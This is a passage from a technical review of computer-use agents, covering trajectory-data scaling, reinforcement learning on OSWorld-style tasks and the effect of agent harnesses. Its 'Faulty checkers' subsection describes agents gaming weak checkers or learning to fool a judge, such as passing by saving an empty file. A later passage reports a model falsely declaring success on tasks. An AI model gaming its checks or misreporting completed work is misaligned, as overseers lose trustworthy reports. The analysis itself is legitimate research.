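| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCUA | Qwen2-VL-7B | 7,000, then 27,000 trajectories | 9.8%, then 18.5% |
| EvoCUA | OpenCUA-72B | 20,000, 226,000 and 1 million samples | Gains of 2.61, 6.79 and 8.12 points |
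| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks | Highest peak with 12,000 tasks |
| CUA-Master | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 63,000, 101,000 and 115,000 tasks, then live training | 54.6% before training, 80.2% at the end |

OpenCUA's smaller set came entirely from Ubuntu, the system that OSWorld uses. The larger one had 10,000 trajectories from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS. In separate experiments, increasing the Ubuntu data from 3,000 to 10,000 trajectories raised the average score on three tests by 72%, and increasing the Windows and macOS data from 3,000 to 14,000 raised it by 125%. That is a relative gain of about 37% to 44% for each doubling. That rate cannot continue for long, since six more doublings from 18.5% would take the OSWorld score past 100%.

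On OpenCUA's project page, XLANG Lab (2025) takes these results as evidence that the agent learned general skills, because data from one operating system also helped on others. The evidence is good, but the transfer was incomplete. Agents trained on Ubuntu did better on OSWorld, and agents trained on Windows and macOS did better on tests that use those systems.

CUA-Gym plots the OSWorld score against steps of reinforcement learning, with one line for each set of tasks. All three runs started from the same fine-tuned model, which scored about 53%. The runs with 1,400 and 3,000 tasks levelled off closer to that score, while the run with 12,000 was still improving. The runs had done the same amount of training at any given step, so the 12,000-task run's advantage probably came from having more distinct tasks. But the largest runs used only one random seed, so chance could explain some of the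 difference.

CUA-Master's scores rose with each round of data. In each round, Yu and colleagues added new tasks to the old ones and trained the original Qwen3.5 model again. The total gain of 25.6 points also includes the effect of a final stage of live training.

Comparing scores from different testers is risky here. Yu and colleagues measured OpenCUA-72B at 59.3%, but its official score is 45.0%. They also measured the general model Qwen3.8-27B at 81.2%, while Zhou and colleagues measured it at 59.2%. If the higher figure is right, Alibaba's next general models matched CUA-Master on OSWorld without any outside training.

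The gains carry over only partly to other tests. CUA-Master gained between 12.6 and 15.6 points on three tests that use Windows or macOS, about half its gain on OSWorld. CUA-Gym's two agents gained 7.6 and 10.4 points on OSWorld but only 3.7 and 2.0 on WebArena, even though most of CUA-Gym's environments are websites. Some of the benefit of synthetic data may therefore come from tasks that resemble OSWorld's in form, even after developers remove close copies.

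### EvoCUA's three rounds

EvoCUA's experiment on OpenCUA-72B covers the widest range of data. It used only rejection fine-tuning. All gains below are relative to the original model.

| Round | Samples | Starting model | Total gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20,000 | OpenCUA-72B | 2.61 | – |
| 2 | 226,000 | Model from round 1 | 6.79 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | OpenCUA-72B | 8.12 | 2.1 |

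The score rose by 4.18 points when the data grew 11.3-fold, from 20,000 to 226,000 samples. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 4.0 points per tenfold increase. Growing the data another 4.4-fold, to one million samples, added 1.33 points, or about 2.1 per tenfold increase.

The gain from new data thus fell by about half. One more point would require 1.8 times as much data at the earlier rate, but at the later rate about three times as much, or roughly three million samples in all.

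The rounds also differ in their starting model, so these results don't give a clean scaling law. The second round continued from a model that had already learned from 20,000 samples, while the third trained OpenCUA-72B again on data from all three rounds. Counting the earlier samples towards the second round's total changes the rates only slightly, to 3.8 and 2.2. But the final gain of 1.33 points is about five OSWorld tasks, less than the usual variation between runs, and three measurements are too few to establish that the curve flattens.

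A sample may also be a single step rather than a whole trajectory. For their initial imitation stage, Xue and colleagues split each trajectory into steps and counted each one as a sample. If they did the same for the million samples, these would come from only tens of thousands of trajectories, the same order of magnitude as OpenCUA's human recordings.

### Why more data might help less

Xue and colleagues attribute part of the decline to redundant steps. An agent may open the wrong menu twice and still finish the task, and a model trained to imitate the whole attempt also learns the redundant steps. Without strict filtering, their models sometimes clicked the same point endlessly or gave conflicting actions for the same screen. They also found that stronger models were more sensitive to this noise. This makes sense because a clumsy step that is normal for a weak agent is worse than what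 a stronger agent would already do.

Data from an outdated version of the model could be another cause. As an agent improves, it makes different mistakes and reaches different screens, so its old attempts become less useful for training it. EvoCUA's third round included many such attempts, and Xue and colleagues hypothesize that they push the model's parameters in the wrong direction.

Data from a different model is not always harmful, though, since Qwen3.5-4B improved greatly when trained on GPT-5.5's trajectories. It may be harmful only when the model that produced it is no better than the one being trained.

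Too little variety would have a similar effect. An agent's successful attempts mostly show what it can already do, so they contain few errors but also little new information. Yu and colleagues argue that tasks from similar sources cover too few skills, so scores level off quickly as data is added.

### More variety and better teachers

CUA-Gym tested the effect of website variety by fine-tuning the same model on three sets of trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6: 3,000 from 10 imitation websites, 3,000 from 80, and 6,000 from the same 80. Adding websites without adding trajectories raised the OSWorld score modestly. Doubling the trajectories on the 80 websites raised it substantially more.

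Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that more trajectories cannot replace a wider range of environments. Their experiment does not establish this, because they did not test a set of 6,000 trajectories from only 10 websites. The experiment may also understate the value of variety, since the added environments were websites and OSWorld mostly tests desktop applications.

CUA-Master looked for weaknesses after each round and targeted them with the next round's data. Later rounds had a larger share of software development and scientific work and a smaller share of business administration. Scores kept rising, as expected if variety prevents them from levelling off. But each round also added more data, so the effect of variety alone is unknown.

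The evidence that better teachers raise scores is stronger. Yu and colleagues varied the model that labels videos, writes tasks and diagnoses errors, and stronger models consistently led to larger gains. When the agent in training did this work for itself, it still improved, but much less. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-4B scored 9.4 points higher after learning from GPT-5.5 than from the weaker Qwen3.5-27B. For comparison, EvoCUA gained 5.5 points when its training data grew from 20,000 samples to a million, though it used a much larger model.

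None of these experiments changed only the teacher or only the variety of the data after the curve had flattened. They show that changing either can raise an agent's score, but not that it restores the earlier gain from each tenfold increase in data.

### Who produced the trajectories?

When an agent is trained on synthetic trajectories, some of its gains can come from the skills of the models that helped make those trajectories. All the projects below relied on other models to some extent.

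| Project | Source of the tasks | Who performed the actions | Other help from models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCUA | Annotators | Annotators; for the 72B agent, also o3 with a grounding model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning |
| AgentTrek | Web tutorials | An automated agent | – |
| VideoAgentTrek | YouTube tutorials | People in the videos | Qwen2.5-VL models identified the actions; GPT-5 wrote the reasoning |
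| OS-Genesis | GPT-4o, after exploration | An automated agent | – |
| EvoCUA | A vision-language model | Qwen3-VL and OpenCUA at first, then the agent itself | A judge model marked redundant steps |
| CUA-Gym | Coding agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, then the agent itself | Models voted on the quality of tasks |
| CUA-Master | Videos, then a model that recombined their operations | People in the videos, then agents on virtual machines | A stronger model diagnosed failed attempts |

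This dependence also applies to human recordings, since OpenCUA's agent did poorly without the reasoning that Claude added to them. For its 72-billion-parameter agent, OpenCUA also added 8,000 trajectories from o3 but did not measure how much they contributed.

However, copying a stronger agent doesn't always raise the score. CUA-Gym's smaller agent scored 54.5% before training and about 53% after learning from 3,578 successful trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts then raised its score to 62.1%, although other models had built the tasks and checkers.

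CUA-Master's 25.6-point gain depended more on outside help. The paper describes the annotator as normally a more powerful model and lists the dependence on capable annotators as a limitation. The small gain from self-annotation suggests that the agent could not have produced most of the improvement alone.

EvoCUA's three rounds are the best evidence that synthetic data has an effect of its own, because the agent gained 8.12 points by learning from its own successful attempts. It may mainly have become more reliable at tasks it could already solve some of the time. The original OpenCUA-72B solved 45% of OSWorld's tasks in a single attempt and about 53% in at least one of three, and that difference is about the size of EvoCUA's gain. If the gain came mainly from reliability, a model that learns only from its own successes will gain less and less as it becomes consistent, unless it also gets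 new tasks that it can only sometimes solve.

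## How much does reinforcement learning in live interfaces add?

An agent that only imitates successful trajectories mostly sees screens where nothing has gone wrong. If it later opens the wrong menu, it may face a screen unlike any in its training data and make further mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the agent practises on a live computer, so it learns from the screens its own actions produce. It also learns from failed attempts, which rejection fine-tuning discards. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoCUA-1.5* that recordings cannot replace this practice, because every action changes the screen, the actions available next and the ways to recover from a mistake.

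### One training cycle

*Qwen-CUA* describes a full cycle of training on verifiable tasks.

1. The system restores the task's starting state on separate virtual machines, so that one attempt cannot affect another.
2. The current model attempts the task up to 20 times, with at most 100 turns per attempt. It samples its outputs at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The system discards attempts spoiled by technical faults, such as a timeout, and keeps the first 16 valid ones.
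4. The checker inspects each machine's final state and gives a reward between 0 and 1.
5. Training raises the probability of the reasoning and actions in better-than-average attempts and lowers it for worse-than-average ones.
6. The machines reset, and the updated model starts on the next tasks.

The size of each change depends on the attempt's advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in its group, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so the advantage is +1.29 for each success and −0.77 for each failure. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is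 zero and the model learns nothing.

Training also limits how far a single update can move the model. The more a token's probability under the updated model differs from its probability under the model that made the attempt, the less the token influences the update.

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with PPO, an older method in which a second model predicts the reward during the attempt. Training uses this prediction, instead of the group average, as the baseline for judging the actual reward. In early tests, PPO produced higher and steadier rewards than the group method. But at first the predictions were often high when rewards were low, so the developers had to train the predictor separately beforehand.

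### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

If an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and the agent will learn nothing from them. Qwen-CUA's developers therefore ran eight trial attempts at every candidate task before reinforcement learning and kept only those with one to seven successes.

*ScaleCUA*, the July 2026 system by Lv, Liu and colleagues, adjusts its choice of tasks during training. It keeps a running estimate of the agent's success rate on each task and favours tasks near 50%. A task with a 10% success rate gets a little over a quarter of the weight of one at 50%. To avoid neglecting the remaining tasks, the system reserves a fifth of each batch for tasks chosen evenly from among them. Without this method, the final OSWorld score fell from 68.7% to 63.7%.

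Another solution is to add a stored success to the group when every new attempt at a hard task fails. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Efficient Multi-turn RL for GUI Agents via Decoupled Training*, using successful trajectories they had collected in advance.

### Why desktops make training difficult

The reward usually comes only at the end of a task, after dozens of steps. If an agent does 29 steps correctly and ruins the task with the thirtieth, training makes all 30 less likely. Over many attempts, the correct steps should still become more likely, because they appear more often in successes. But longer tasks need more attempts for this to work, and each attempt takes longer, as *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) points out. Its method saves states from the middle of tasks so that the agent can practise from there without repeating the beginning.

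Developers can also judge individual steps. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), a model grades possible actions on screens the agent reached, so the agent can learn from useful steps in failed attempts. *ComputerSD* adds feedback after every action. With this feedback, one model needed about 56% as many trajectories to match training on final outcomes alone, and another needed about 22%. However, the feedback cut trajectories per hour from about 370 to 210. If those speeds apply to both models, the first took almost as long to train as it would have without the feedback, and the second took about 40% as long.

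Splitting attempts into separate steps gives longer attempts more influence on the model, so a failed attempt of 50 steps would count five times as much as a successful one of 10. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) corrects this by dividing each attempt's credit among its steps, and Huang and colleagues use a correction with the same aim.

Long attempts also contain more screenshots than a model can process at once. Qwen-CUA's training cuts each attempt into overlapping slices and gives every slice the reward of the whole attempt. Lv and colleagues keep a sliding window of recent screenshots, which made training 2.83 times as fast as treating every step as a separate example.

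The number of screenshots in the window can affect success as well as speed. In one task, the agent had to save all open blog articles as PDFs, named by title, in a particular folder. With five screenshots it succeeded in seven of eight attempts, but with one, eight or fifteen it never succeeded. With one, it forgot the naming rule, and with eight or more it tended to repeat actions. Across OSWorld, the success rate varied much less. It was 58.9% with five screenshots, 56.4% with one and 56.8% with fifteen.

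Real programs are slow too. Li and colleagues note that an attempt at an OSWorld task can last tens of minutes. If the system waits for the slowest attempt in a batch, most machines sit idle. Their system starts a new attempt whenever a machine becomes free and keeps training in the meantime. This increased the use of the simulated computers 5.5-fold and training throughput 1.9-fold, but some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and training has to correct for the difference.

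### Faulty checkers

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts. If the checker tests only whether a file with the right name exists, an agent can pass by saving an empty one. If the other seven attempts fail, this false success has an advantage of +2.65, and training strongly reinforces the shortcut.

Automatic checkers are often wrong. In *ScaleCUA*, a human expert reviewed ten attempts for each application and agreed with the checkers in 82.5% of cases. The audit does not separate false passes, which an agent can exploit, from valid solutions that the checkers rejected.

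The UI-TARS-2 developers used a version of the model to judge attempts at open-ended web tasks from the written history and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, the judge had an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100, a measure that accounts for both missed successes and false passes, and its rate of false passes was relatively high. The developers inspected rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of exploitation. They argue that a wrongly rewarded attempt still contains many correct steps. That is plausible if the agent narrowly failed without exploiting the judge, but not if it has learned to fool the judge, because training would then reinforce the steps that do so.

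*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that reliable signals that a task is complete are rare on real desktops. Developers can write a checker for a generated spreadsheet task much more easily than for real office work, so their most reliable rewards are for tasks that resemble OSWorld's.

### Scores before and after

The table gives OSWorld scores before and after reinforcement learning, some from the original test and some from the repaired one. A dash means no figure is given with the score.

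| Agent | Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points | Step limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B with ARPO | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.9% | 29.9% | 3.0 | – |
| UI-TARS-2 | Its own model after supervised fine-tuning | 43.0% | 47.5% | 4.5 | – |
| CUA-Gym, smaller agent | Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters, after imitation | About 53% | 62.1% | About 9 | – |
| ComputerRL, ablation | Qwen2.5-14B after imitation | 31.9% | 45.8% | 13.9 | – |
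| DART-GUI-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.5% | 42.1% | 14.6 | 30 |
| ScaleCUA | Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 68.7% | 26.9 | 50 |
| ScaleCUA | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 33.9% | 67.7% | 33.8 | 50 |
| EvoCUA-1.5 | – | – | 63.2% | – | – |

Li and colleagues trained DART-GUI-7B from the same starting model as the *ARPO* (2025) agent listed by Lai and colleagues, but DART-GUI-7B gained nearly five times as much. The method and the amount of practice therefore matter a great deal. However, Li and colleagues appear to have trained it on OSWorld's own tasks, and *ARPO* reports strong gains on tasks like those used in training but hardly any on other kinds, so some of DART-GUI-7B's gain may be specific to OSWorld.

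UI-TARS-2 is better evidence that gains carry over to other kinds of interface, because most of its interface training tasks were on websites. Reinforcement learning still raised its score by 4.5 points on OSWorld's desktop tasks and by 8.7 points on AndroidWorld's phone tasks. The OSWorld gain is small enough for chance or test settings to matter. *ScaleCUA* lists the same agent at 53.1% with 100 steps, 5.6 points above the figure in ByteDance's report.

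The ablation in *ComputerRL* separates the effects of the training stages most clearly. Qwen2.5-14B scored 15.2% without training and 31.9% after imitating successful trajectories from several models. A first phase of reinforcement learning raised the score to 42.0%. Progress then stalled because the agent had settled into a narrow range of actions and had little new to learn from. Lai and colleagues fine-tuned it on a varied selection of its own earlier successes, which made its actions more varied but left the score almost unchanged at 41.5%. A second phase of reinforcement learning then raised the score to 45.8%.

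ComputerRL's agents could call functions inside programs as well as click, so their scores don't measure screen operation alone. Adding such functions raised GPT-4o's score from 11.2% to 26.2% without further training.

ScaleCUA has by far the largest gains, but only part of them comes from the final reinforcement learning. Lv and colleagues first trained each model on an initial pool of generated tasks. They then used its attempts to improve the pool, splitting failed tasks into easier ones and combining solved tasks into harder ones. Training on the improved pool added 4.1 points. The starting score is also uncertain, since Qwen3.5-9B scores 43.9% in the ablation, which would make the gain 24.8 points.

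Live practice probably contributed a lot to ScaleCUA's result. EvoCUA-8B and one version of ScaleCUA both started from Qwen3-VL-8B, but EvoCUA-8B learned mainly from stored attempts. With a limit of 50 steps, EvoCUA-8B scored 46.1% and the ScaleCUA version scored 67.7%. The two projects used different tasks, so live practice may not account for the whole 21.6-point gap. ScaleCUA's training also reduced the difference between its starting models from eight points to one.

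EvoCUA-1.5 scored 63.2%, 6.5 points above EvoCUA-32B's 56.7%. Xue and colleagues had done only preliminary reinforcement learning for the earlier agent, and saw rewards rise steadily. It is unclear how much of the 6.5-point gain came from reinforcement learning, because the new project also changed the selection of tasks and the published summary gives no score for the agent before reinforcement learning.

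### Qwen-CUA's final run and its whole programme

Reinforcement learning looks much less important in the final run of *Qwen-CUA*. The average score on held-out tasks from several applications rose from 0.734 before the run to a peak of 0.770 after 800 updates, then slipped to 0.762 when the run ended after 1,000 updates. The developers chose the model with the peak score, which probably overstates the true gain slightly because it was the highest of many noisy measurements.

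Scores on the training tasks rose from an early low near 0.49 to about 0.64, much more than scores on the held-out tasks. Part of the difference may come from practice that did not carry over to new tasks. Scores on the held-out tasks also started higher, which left less room for improvement.

Over the whole programme, the gain was far larger. Alibaba's general model Qwen3.7 scored 73.3% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps, and Qwen-CUA scored 86.2%. This gain came from several rounds of training, each with the following steps:

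1. The developers looked for tasks that the current model still failed and for applications in which it was weak.
2. They collected new demonstrations for those weaknesses, from stronger or updated models and from people.
3. They trained a fresh model on the revised demonstrations, always starting from the same earlier version of the base model.
4. They tested this new model on the verifiable tasks and selected those that it solved only some of the time.
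5. They ran reinforcement learning on the selected tasks and used the result to plan the next round.

The 3.6-point gain in the final run probably understates what reinforcement learning contributed to the programme. Earlier runs helped reveal which demonstrations were missing, and models improved by those runs may have supplied some of them. The fine-tuned model that scored 0.734 could therefore already have benefited from earlier reinforcement learning. UI-TARS-2's 4.5-point gain has the same limitation, because its developers added successful attempts from each round of reinforcement learning to the next round's supervised data.

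The 12.9-point gap between Qwen3.7 and Qwen-CUA overstates the contribution of reinforcement learning in live interfaces, because it also includes the effects of new demonstrations, human recordings and a longer visual memory. Qwen3.7 is a comparison model and has not been confirmed as Qwen-CUA's starting point. The developers also switched off Qwen3.7's long reasoning in the tests they ran themselves, which may have lowered its score.

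*Qwen-CUA* plots rising scores across successive development versions but warns against reading the slope as a scaling law. Between versions, the models that supplied demonstrations, the mix of supervised data, the range of applications and the reinforcement learning tasks all changed. The plot therefore shows that the programme as a whole kept raising scores, but it can't be used to estimate how many points another 10,000 tasks or another 1,000 updates would add.

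Across these projects, a single stage of reinforcement learning usually added 3 to 15 points. Projects that also kept renewing their tasks gained more, up to about 34 points for ScaleCUA. Developers of the best closed models do not publish scores from before and after this stage, so those models' gains could be anywhere in this range or above it.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach an agent to do tasks it could not do before, or only makes it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. If it only improves reliability, the starting model limits the gains.

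Pass@k, the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of k attempts, can help distinguish greater reliability from new abilities. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks in one attempt and 65% in at least one of 64 attempts. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 60% but leaves the 64-attempt rate at 65%, the agent has become more reliable. If the 64-attempt rate rises to 80%, the agent can now solve tasks that it almost never solved before.

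The number of attempts must be large, though. If the success rate on one task rises from 5% to 30%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 34% to 94%, even though the agent could already do the task. Running dozens of attempts per task takes a lot of machine time, since each one can last many minutes. *ScaleCUA* reports pass@k for up to eight attempts, but it compares different screenshot windows, not the same model before and after training.

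The training method supports the reliability view. It can reinforce only actions that the agent has tried, and the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. UI-TARS-2 also stopped improving on some of the browser games used in its training, and its developers attribute this to a limit in the starting model's reasoning. Its score on the puzzle Gem-11 fell from 84.9 to 63.9.

Results in other games suggest that reinforcement learning added new abilities. UI-TARS-2's score in Free-the-key rose from 0.0 before reinforcement learning to 0.7 afterwards, compared with 5.5 for people. In Infinity-Loop, its score rose from 1.6 to 6.1, close to the human score of 6.6. The developers regard the gains in games that began near zero as evidence that the agent's reasoning improved. But a score of zero in a short test does not prove that the agent could never succeed, because training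 gives it many more attempts and the developers raised the difficulty gradually.

Better reliability alone also probably doesn't explain ScaleCUA's gains. If it did, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking would already have been capable of about two thirds of OSWorld's tasks while completing only one third in a typical attempt. OpenCUA-72B's success rate rose by only about eight points when it had three attempts instead of one. More attempts would increase that difference, but probably not enough for inconsistency to explain a 34-point gain.

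The two views are easier to reconcile for long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 80% of the time, and a task requires 30 correct steps in a row. It will succeed about once in 800 attempts, so the task looks impossible. If training on shorter tasks raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in five attempts, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it already knew.

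ComputerRL's results fit this explanation. The second phase of reinforcement learning raised the success rate on tasks that use several applications from 18.9% to 27.2%, while the rate on basic operating-system tasks only returned to the 83.3% it had reached after the first phase. Renewing the task pool can extend the process, because the agent begins to succeed occasionally at tasks that were once too hard, which makes them useful for training.

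Making an agent more reliable does not help it complete a task if it never tries one of the necessary steps. Qwen-CUA's developers collected human demonstrations for specialised programs such as Blender and computer-aided design tools because the necessary knowledge is hard to discover from a reward at the end of the task.

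## How much can a better harness add to the same model?

Training a model for computer use takes a large budget, but anyone with access to a model can build a better harness for it. On OSWorld, better harnesses have added between 0 and 33 points. The gains were largest when the model lacked a specific skill that the harness could supply. For some recent models, most of the apparent gain disappeared once the developer fixed its own harness.

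### The parts of a harness

Developers add parts to a plain harness to deal with particular failures.

| Part | Failure it addresses | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding model | The plan is right but the click misses | A second model finds the position of the button |
| Code as an action | A long series of clicks gives many chances for error | The agent runs a command or script instead |
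| Planning and memory | The agent loses track of the goal or of earlier results | The harness keeps a plan, notes and summaries |
| Completion check | The agent stops too early | A separate model call inspects the result first |
| Loop detection | The agent repeats an action that does nothing | The harness forces a change of method |
| Search | The agent doesn't know the procedure | A model with web access returns written instructions |
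| Zoom | Text or icons are too small to read | The harness returns an enlarged part of the screen |
| Batched actions | Runs are slow and costly | The agent issues several actions in one response |

*VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of several parts working together. The task was to make the barely visible slide numbers in a presentation red. The agent changed one master slide, the template that controls the look of other slides, and announced that it had finished. The completion check rejected this because the number on the screen was still grey. The agent then searched for instructions, learned that a presentation can have several master slides, and found and changed the second one. The check rejected this too, because the agent had not saved the file. The agent's third attempt passed.

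Batched actions mainly save time. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks, with partial credit for incomplete work. The model scored 91.6% whether it could issue several actions per response or only one, but the average time per task was 127 seconds with batching and 183 seconds without it.

Even the delay before a screenshot affects how long tasks take. Most harnesses take two or three seconds to carry out an action and return the next screenshot. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to a few hundredths of a second at most, GPT-6 Astra's time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The screenshot often arrived before the program had reacted. In one case, the agent opened the "Save As" window, but the screenshot didn't show it, and the agent requested another one 5.8 seconds later.

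### Large gains for o3

The largest gains on a fixed model came in the summer of 2025 with OpenAI's o3. The scores below are the test maintainers' results, as reproduced by Yutori.

| Set-up | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 with Jedi | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| o3 with GTA1 | – | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| o3 with Agent S2.5 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

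Jedi, a separate grounding model, made up for o3's inaccurate clicking. Agent S2.5, a fuller harness, scored only five points higher than o3 with Jedi at 100 steps, and it scored lower at 15 steps. So most of the gain from a harness here probably came from better clicking.

GTA1 adds a choice between possible actions. At each step, o3 proposes eight next actions in words, such as clicking the blue button. A judge, which can be o3 itself, picks one based on the task and the current screen. If the action needs a screen position, a grounding model supplies it. The agent has to choose before acting because it can't undo many actions on a real computer.

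Savarese and colleagues trained the grounding model by reinforcement learning, rewarding any click that landed inside the target. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict the exact centre of a button, so it penalises off-centre clicks that would have worked.

GTA1's ablation suggests that choosing among several proposals at each step contributed little. On the original OSWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, GTA1 scored 41.3% with one proposal per step and 43.4% with eight. With a limit of 100 steps, it scored 43.4% and 45.2%. These gains of about two points are small enough to be due to chance.

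Savarese and colleagues also combined two planners with two sizes of grounding model, all with 100 steps on the repaired test.

| Planner | 7-billion grounding model | 32-billion grounding model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Replacing o3 with GPT-5 as the planner added about eight points with either grounding model. Using the larger grounding model added just over two points with either planner, although it was far more accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro (63.6% against 50.1%). Once o3 could click reasonably well, a better planner raised the score more than more accurate clicking did.

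*CoAct-1* (2025) describes a harness that combines three OpenAI models. It uses o3 to plan, o4-mini to write code, and computer-use-preview, which was trained for the purpose, to operate the screen. The system scored 59.9% with 100 steps, while o3 alone scored 23.0% and computer-use-preview alone 30.5%. These scores don't show how much a harness adds to one model, because each model contributes skills that the others may lack.

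A harness adds less to a model that can already operate a screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28.0% by itself on the original OSWorld with 100 steps, and 34.5% in the Agent S2 harness with 50 steps. Training can also give o3 the screen skills it lacked. OpenAI's computer-use version of o3 scored 42.9% on the same test with 200 steps, close to the 45.2% that GTA1 reached by adding a grounding model and a judge to the ordinary o3.

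### Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, could click accurately without help. Its scores show how much the harness can change the same model's results. All the scores below come from runs limited to 100 steps, except Anthropic's own, for which Steel.dev lists no limit.

| Harness | OSWorld-Verified | Can run code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own | 66.3% | – |
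| Agent S3, average of five runs | 66.0% | Yes |
| UiPath Screen Agent | 67.1% | No |
| HIPPO | 74.5% | Yes |
| VLAA-GUI with the Seed 1.8 grounding model | 74.9% | Yes |
| VLAA-GUI with the MAI-UI grounding model | 76.3% | Yes |

HIPPO added 8 points, and the better version of VLAA-GUI added 10. The ability to run code cannot explain those gains on its own, because Agent S3 could also run code and added nothing. The choice of grounding model explains little of the difference, since replacing Seed 1.8 with MAI-UI raised VLAA-GUI's score by only 1.4 points.

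Han and colleagues did not remove VLAA-GUI's other parts one at a time with Claude Opus 4.5, so the source of most of the ten-point gain is unknown. They did so with two other models, and focused on the following three parts:

- **Completion check.** The model turns the task into a list of conditions that it could see on the screen, and checks them at every step. When it believes they are all met, a separate model call reviews the original instruction and the recent steps. The attempt can end as a success only if both agree.
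- **Loop detection.** If the same action twice produces no visible change, the agent must switch to another way of doing it, for example from a keyboard shortcut to a menu. If the same screen appears three times, it must change its strategy. A model also reviews the recent steps after every action and can order a change.
- **Search.** The agent can ask a "how to" question, and a Gemini model with web search replies with a short tutorial.

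| Version of VLAA-GUI | Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 63.1% | 68.8% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Without completion check | 66.0% | 67.3% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| Without loop detection | 58.9% | 67.0% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| Without search | 62.5% | 65.8% | 68.9% | 70.0% |

The most useful harness component to add depends on the model and the step limit. Loop detection raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 4.2 points with a 50-step limit but added almost nothing to Claude Sonnet 4.6's with a 100-step limit, probably because Sonnet got stuck about half as often. The completion check lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.9 points with 50 steps and raised it by 1.4 with 100. The agent needs extra steps after the check rejects an attempt, so the check may help only when enough steps remain to fix the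 problem. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The check also left most false claims of success in place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly declared success on 105 tasks without the check and 91 with it, and those 91 made up 92% of its remaining failures. The same model did the work and judged it, so it may often have missed the same requirement twice. A screenshot also can't show every mistake in a file.

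Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with the full system than with Anthropic's plain harness. It scored 69.2% with only the code and grounding parts, and adding the three parts above raised this to 71.7%. The maintainers had measured it at 72.1% with Anthropic's harness. That harness gives the model the tools it was designed to use, and replacing them may have lowered the score about as much as the extra parts raised it.

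VLAA-GUI's components made a much larger difference on WindowsAgentArena, a test of 154 Windows tasks, than on OSWorld. With Gemini 3 Flash and 50 steps, VLAA-GUI scored 60.4%. Removing search lowered the score by 11.0 points, removing the completion check by 9.1, and removing loop detection by 7.8. These drops are harder to attribute to chance than those on OSWorld.

Han and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 60 OSWorld tasks, with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro doing the coding and searching. The three parts together raised the score from 65.1% to 77.2%, a gain of about seven tasks. But model calls per task rose from 28 to 47, and the number of tokens more than doubled. So a harness can use much more computation while keeping to the same step limit.

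### Faults in the plain harness

These comparisons depend on a native score measuring what the model can do without help. But in 2026, several of Anthropic's models scored much higher after the company repaired its own harness. According to Steel.dev, which draws on Anthropic's system cards (the reports published with its models), Anthropic fixed the zoom tool and raised the output limit to 128,000 tokens per turn.

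| Model | Earlier native score | Score with the revised harness | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 78.5% | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 82.8% | +4.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% | 85.4% | +5.8 |

The earlier Sonnet score comes from the maintainers and the revised Opus score from gentic.news. The others are Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic fixed the zoom tool and raised the token limit at the same time, and nobody has published their separate effects. A faulty zoom tool can hide details that the model needs to read. A low token limit can cut off the model's reasoning before it chooses an action, so raising the limit may add test-time compute as well as fix a fault. The revised score for Mythos Preview is an average of five runs at maximum effort. If the earlier run used less effort, part of the increase came from the extra effort rather than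 the fixes.

The repairs greatly reduce the apparent value of other companies' harnesses. They lower the Shapley share of Pointer's harness, calculated earlier, from 7.5 points to 1.9. VLAA-GUI with Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes from about level with the native score to nearly seven points below it. Steel.dev's list has no revised score for Claude Opus 4.5. If the same repairs would have added five or six points to that model's score, VLAA-GUI's ten-point gain would fall by more than half.

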